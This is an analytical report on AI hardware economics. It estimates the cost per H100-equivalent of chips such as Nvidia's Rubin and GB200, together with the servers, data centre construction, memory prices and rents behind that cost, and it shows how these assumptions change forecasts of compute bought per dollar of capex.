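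Estimates of Rubin's price differ in what they include. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Bernstein also estimates $55,000 per GPU but lists high-bandwidth memory separately, at about $1.09 million per rack, or $15,000 per GPU, which would bring the full chip to $70,000. It is unclear whether Morgan Stanley's price includes this memory. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), assumes $80,500 per GPU, but this figure includes a share of the server and is closer to a hardware cost than a chip price.

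| Chip | Price | Per H100e at 16 bits | Per H100e at 8 bits | Per H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2025) | $26,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | $14,600 | $14,600 | $14,600 |
| GB300 | $43,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 | $11,300 |
| Rubin, Morgan Stanley | $55,000 | $13,600 | $6,200 | $6,200 |
| Rubin, Bernstein, memory added | $70,000 | $17,300 | $7,900 | $7,900 |
| Rubin, Goldman Sachs, server costs included | $80,500 | $19,900 | $9,100 | $9,100 |

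Rubin costs roughly half as much per H100e as the GB200 at 8 bits, even with Bernstein's memory prices, but about the same or more at 16 bits. If a forecaster counts Rubin as 8.8 H100e and then converts the total into FLOP using the H100's 16-bit speed, as Dean's method does for earlier chips, the result will overstate Rubin's 16-bit output by a factor of 2.2.

Part of the apparent fall also comes from combining prices from different sources. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that Morgan Stanley estimates a 57% rise in GPU costs from Blackwell to Rubin, which implies about $35,000 for a Blackwell GPU. Epoch AI's price for the GB300 is $43,000. The cost per H100e at 8 bits falls by 55%, from $13,900 to $6,200, using only Morgan Stanley's prices, and by 63% using Epoch AI's price for the GB300 and Morgan Stanley's for Rubin.

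The price of memory bandwidth has not tracked the price of compute. IFP found that the H200 and the B300 offered similar bandwidth per dollar, so Blackwell saved little on work that depends on bandwidth. Rubin has 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, less than the 22 that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported in January 2026. Even so, at $55,000 it costs about $2,900 per terabyte per second, compared with $5,400 for the GB300.

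Rubin will lower the average market price per H100e only as fast as its share of chip spending grows. Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Rubin systems in its fiscal third quarter, around 20% of its data centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. If a fifth of all chip spending went to Rubin at $6,200 per H100e, and the rest went to chips at the 8-bit average of $13,600, the average would fall to about $11,000.

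### Memory prices and Nvidia's margin

The largest threat to further falls in the price per H100-equivalent is the price of memory. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory had grown from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Varying all the component costs to their extremes gives a range of 54% to 73% for the later figure. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

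These are shares of production cost, which is much lower than the price buyers pay. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's price study. The four designers spent $32 billion on memory, about a sixth of that total. If memory doubled in price and designers passed on only the extra cost, chips would become roughly 16% more expensive. The increase would be much larger if designers also added their usual margin.

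Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, the latest type of high-bandwidth memory. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects the price of this memory to rise from about $16.60 per GB to $53 in 2027. That would raise the memory cost of one GPU from $4,800 to $15,300. Suppose the $55,000 GPU price includes memory at the old rate. If Nvidia passed on only the $10,500 increase, the cost at 8 bits would rise from $6,200 to $7,400 per H100e. If it kept a 75% margin on the extra memory cost, the GPU's price would rise by $42,000 and the cost per H100e would reach $11,000.

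Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass on the cost of memory to buyers. A $55,000 chip with a 75% margin leaves only $13,750 for production, less than the memory alone would cost in 2027, so the price would have to rise or the margin would have to fall. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data centre GPUs at roughly 75% in May 2026 and note that this margin gives buyers a reason to consider other chips. Competition could matter more than memory prices. If Nvidia had to accept Broadcom's 60% margin, its prices would fall by 37.5% at the same production cost, and a $55,000 Rubin would sell for about $34,000, or $3,900 per H100e.

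It is uncertain how long memory will stay expensive. Lee and Greenbaum consider the shortage temporary and expect new factories and better yields to bring prices back to normal. So far, memory makers have had little trouble charging more. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, July 2026) reported that memory for the GPUs in one rack of Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, would cost about $1.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capex to more expensive components, and Meta raised its 2026 capex range by $10 billion for the same reason. A forecaster who converts those budgets at last year's cost per H100e would count the extra money as extra compute.

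## From chip price to data centre cost, and how far the result can move

To run a model, a chip needs a server, a network connecting that server to others, and a building with power and cooling. Each adds to the cost per H100e. Estimates of how much come from several sources and aren't always consistent.

### Servers and networks

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and that the whole server sold for about 38% more, or $34,000 per GPU, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data. Prices then fell, and Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the server at about $190,000 for a typical hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies). Network equipment, storage and other items brought the total to $250,000, or $31,250 per GPU.

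That server costs $23,750 per GPU, less than the $26,000 that Epoch AI uses for the 2025 chip alone. Epoch AI set its figure high partly because its average includes the more expensive H200, and partly because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from whole servers. A forecaster who added 38% to $26,000 would get a server cost of almost $36,000 per GPU, so combining one source's mark-up with another's chip price is risky.

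SemiAnalysis estimates a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Patel and Nishball give a hyperscaler price of $3.1 million, and the bank HSBC gives only $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Smaller buyers pay more. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for racks of the newer GB300.

Patel and Nishball put the GB200 rack at $3.9 million, including networking and storage. That is $54,200 per GPU, or $21,400 per H100e, close to Dean's $20,000 for a B200. Their H100 figure of $31,250 is well below his $40,000. By Patel and Nishball's figures, hardware cost per H100e fell by 31% from the H100 to the GB200, while Epoch AI's chip-only cost fell by 44%. Epoch AI's high H100 price may explain much of the difference, but servers and networks may not get cheaper as fast as chips do.

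### Adding the building

Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a data centre from its IT power, the electrical capacity available to computing equipment. The *Methodology* for its data centre database uses $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. The rate is the same for every type of chip.

To get a cost per H100e, we need the IT power that each chip requires:

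IT power per chip = server power per chip × 1.14

An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), according to the cloud company Spheron. Dividing by eight and applying the factor of 1.14 for computing equipment outside the AI servers gives 1.45 kW of IT power per H100, which costs about $55,000 at $38 per watt. A GB200 GPU draws 1.2 kW by itself, and Epoch AI's combined factor of 1.74 for the server and other equipment raises this to 2.09 kW. At the same rate, that is $79,000 per GPU, or $31,400 per H100e.

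The model's hardware cost for the GB200 is $54,300 per GPU, almost the same as Patel and Nishball's $54,200. For the H100 it is $37,800, a fifth more than their estimate. The table uses Patel and Nishball's hardware prices and adds construction at $12 per watt.

| | H100 | GB200, per GPU | GB200, per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $23,750 | $43,100 | $17,000 |
| Server, network and storage | $31,250 | $54,200 | $21,400 |
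| Construction | $17,400 | $25,100 | $9,900 |
| Full data centre cost | $48,700 | $79,200 | $31,400 |

At $9,900 per H100e, construction costs more than twice the $4,000 that Dean's totals imply for 2026. The full cost is about 30% above the $24,000 those totals imply.

Recent financing deals give some support to the $12 billion figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres for Anthropic, whose developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. That is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, with individual sites ranging from $7.7 billion to $13.3 billion. These figures exclude any money the developers put in themselves. For the hardware, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems, so the cost per gigawatt may be well above Epoch AI's $26 billion.

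Press reports seldom specify which costs they include. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) explains how the same gigawatt site could be reported at four prices: $10 billion for the infrastructure, $30 billion for the hardware, $45 billion for both, or $60 billion for a five-year rental contract. The site has about 400,000 GB200 GPUs, or 1 million H100e, so the cost per H100e would range from $10,000 to $60,000 depending on which price was reported.

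### Real sites

Epoch AI applies its model to individual data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate their power and chips. Its *Colossus 1* covers the Memphis site that xAI opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Colossus 2* cover two much larger sites with Blackwell chips. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers an Indiana campus with Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives the figures for Lake Mariner, a TPU site in New York State.

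| Site and date | Chips | H100e | IT power | Modelled cost | Power per H100e | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Sept 2024 | H100 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3B | 1.39 kW | $53,000 |
| Colossus 2, Aug 2026 | B200, B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8B | 0.85 kW | $32,200 |
| Abilene, Nov 2026 | B200, B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2B | 0.81 kW | $30,600 |
| Lake Mariner, Oct 2026 | TPU v7 | 293,000 | 210 MW | $8.0B | 0.72 kW | $27,300 |
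| New Carlisle, Oct 2026 | Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3B | 1.27 kW | $48,000 |
| Horinger, Nov 2026 | Ascend 910B, 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4B | 2.10 kW | $79,000 |

The last column is the power column multiplied by about $38 per watt, so a chip that needs twice the power for the same performance is listed at twice the cost, whatever its owner paid for it.

New Carlisle is the clearest case. At $4,000 each, its Trainium2 chips cost about $6,000 per H100e, but the modelled cost of the site is eight times that. Part of the gap is real, because chips that use more power need more building and cooling. At $12 per watt, construction comes to $15,200 per H100e, compared with $9,700 at Abilene. The other $33,000 is hardware, and the model's figure for this is probably far too high, because it assumes about $21,600 of hardware for every $4,000 chip.

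Epoch AI justifies the single rate by noting that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. That holds for Nvidia, whose H100 and GB200 both cost about $18 per watt of IT power for the chip alone, but Trainium2 costs about $5. If its servers and networks cost the same per watt as the GB200's, roughly $8, the total with construction would be $25 per watt. New Carlisle would then have cost about $26 billion, or $32,000 per H100e, about the same as Abilene.

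DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives a still lower figure for the campus, $11 billion. At Epoch AI's rate, that would not quite pay for building the 1,037 MW now in operation, even without chips.

Other estimates also suggest that hardware cost per watt varies. According to the technology site Wccftech, Morgan Stanley estimated that the GPUs for a 100 MW data centre would cost between $367 million and $2.27 billion, depending on the chip.

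Horinger's $79,000 is even less reliable as a price, because the model applies the same rate in China as in the United States. It is better evidence of how much power Huawei's chips need, since the site has 7% of Colossus 2's compute but 18% of its IT power. Horinger's H100e count is also uncertain. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, Wuhu, from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 after revising its view of which chips were there. The power estimate barely changed and the modelled cost stayed at about $7.5 billion, so the cost per H100e rose from $77,000 to $142,000.

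### What $100 billion buys

Suppose a company has capex of $100 billion, spends half of it on AI hardware and buys only GB200s at $21,400 per H100e. It gets 2.3 million H100e. The table shows how this result changes when the assumptions are varied one at a time, and then together.

| Assumption changed | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware share: 33% or 70% | 1.5M | 3.3M |
| Cost category: full data centre or chip-only | 1.6M | 3.4M |
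| Chip mix: half the hardware money on H100s or half on Rubin | 2.0M | 3.9M |
| Hardware share and chip mix together | 1.3M | 5.5M |
| All three together | 0.9M | 8.0M |

The two shares are Dean's figures for Amazon in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025. For Rubin, the table uses Goldman Sachs's figure of $9,100 per H100e, which includes the server, or Morgan Stanley's $6,200 where the category covers only chips.

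Uncertainty about hardware share and chip mix can together change the result about fourfold. The forecaster chooses the cost category, and choosing one that doesn't match the spending being converted widens the range to about ninefold.

Microsoft's 70% is also close to the upper limit. Hardware accounts for 68% of the cost of an AI data centre in Epoch AI's model, so a company could spend 70% of its capex on AI hardware only if it leased some of its buildings or had already paid for them.

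For a given budget, the amount of compute is inversely proportional to the cost per H100e. If the hardware cost were $10,700 instead of $21,400, the same $50 billion would buy 4.7 million H100e, twice as many. Underestimating the cost distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same percentage. A cost estimate that is 25% too low makes the compute estimate 33% too high, while one that is 25% too high makes it 20% too low.

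Longer forecasts add uncertainty about the trend. Epoch AI's interval for the yearly improvement in chip price-performance runs from 36% to 66%. Over three years, those rates compound to improvements of 2.5 and 4.6 times, a 1.8-fold difference. If the hardware cost per H100e followed the same trend, it would fall from $21,400 to $8,500 at the slow end or $4,700 at the fast end, and $50 billion would buy either 5.9 million or 10.7 million H100e.

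### Checking the trend against growth rates

If AI hardware's share of capex stays constant, growth in new compute should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' capex at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 1.8x a year. In an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Juniewicz and You found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. Dividing 2.5 by 1.8 gives a price-performance gain of about 1.4x a year.

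That rate is close to the 1.45x in Epoch AI's price study before adjusting for inflation, which is the right figure to compare with unadjusted spending. It is above the 1.3x that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses as a historical rate.

Agreement on growth is weak evidence that $21,400 is the right level, because Epoch AI's compute figures already depend on its price estimates. If every price estimate were 20% too high, every chip count would be wrong but the growth rate would be the same.

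Evidence from individual machines gives a slower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year.

Those rates are 2.5x and 2x a year, so performance per dollar of hardware improved by only about 1.26x a year. Over three years, that rate halves the cost per H100e, while 1.45x a year cuts it by two thirds.

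Vanguard's consensus forecast for capital spending in 2027 is about $1.1 trillion, 1.4 times the 2026 figure. If price-performance grows by 1.45x, new compute would grow by about 2.1x. Dean projects that production will grow by 2.4x that year, which would require a price-performance gain of about 1.7x. The consensus for 2028 is $1.2 trillion, so almost all further growth in yearly compute purchases would have to come from cheaper compute.

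### From spending to working chips

Companies pay for much of a data centre long before it starts operating. At Abilene, builders began clearing land in May 2024. The first building was fully operational in September 2025, about three months after Oracle began delivering racks. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight buildings opened in November 2026.

In a growing company, this delay lowers the share of capex that buys hardware. Suppose a company pays for next year's buildings this year, and its hardware purchases grow by 1.8x a year. For every $26 billion it spends on hardware, it spends $21.6 billion on buildings for next year's larger purchases, instead of the $12 billion needed to house this year's. Hardware is then 55% of its capex, not 68%. If growth stopped, the share would return to 68%, and total capex would fall more than compute purchases.

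The shorter delay between sale and operation also matters. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if chips take one quarter to start working, or 12 million if they take two.

### Lifespan and yearly cost

Epoch AI also models the yearly cost of a 1 GW site with GB200s, spreading the capital cost over the life of each asset and adding electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The total is $8.5 billion a year, rising to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The site holds about 1.2 million H100e, so the yearly cost per H100e is about $7,000, with a range of $5,800 to $10,700 across those lifetimes.

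Chip lifespan has much less effect on the total stock of compute while purchases grow quickly. If yearly additions grow 2.5x each year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all compute ever installed, and those more than four years old less than 3%, so retiring chips a year early hardly changes the total.

### Rents rose while hardware got cheaper

Like purchase prices, an owner's hourly costs per H100e fall from the H100 to the newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a hyperscaler's cost in July 2026 at $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200, which is $0.74 per H100e for the GB200. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, the GB300 costs $2.31 an hour, or $0.91 per H100e at 8 bits.

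Rental prices, by contrast, rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in 2026 and attributed it to a surge in demand for AI models, especially for coding. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The listings changed from month to month, so some of the newest group's increase probably reflects more powerful chips entering the sample.

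For a company that rents, a 40% higher rental price means 29% less compute for the same money. A forecaster who divided Anthropic's 2026 spending by a 2025 rental price would overestimate its compute by 40%, even with a perfect estimate of hardware costs.

The podcaster Dwarkesh argues that rents depend on how much money AI models can earn per chip, and that chip supply, which roughly triples each year, is growing too slowly to offset the rise in those earnings. He points out that large, secure blocks of compute cost even more than posted prices suggest. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, about twice the spot price. Using 8-bit performance to convert to H100e, that is roughly $39,000 per H100e per year, more than the $31,400 per H100e it costs to buy GB200s and build the data centre around them.
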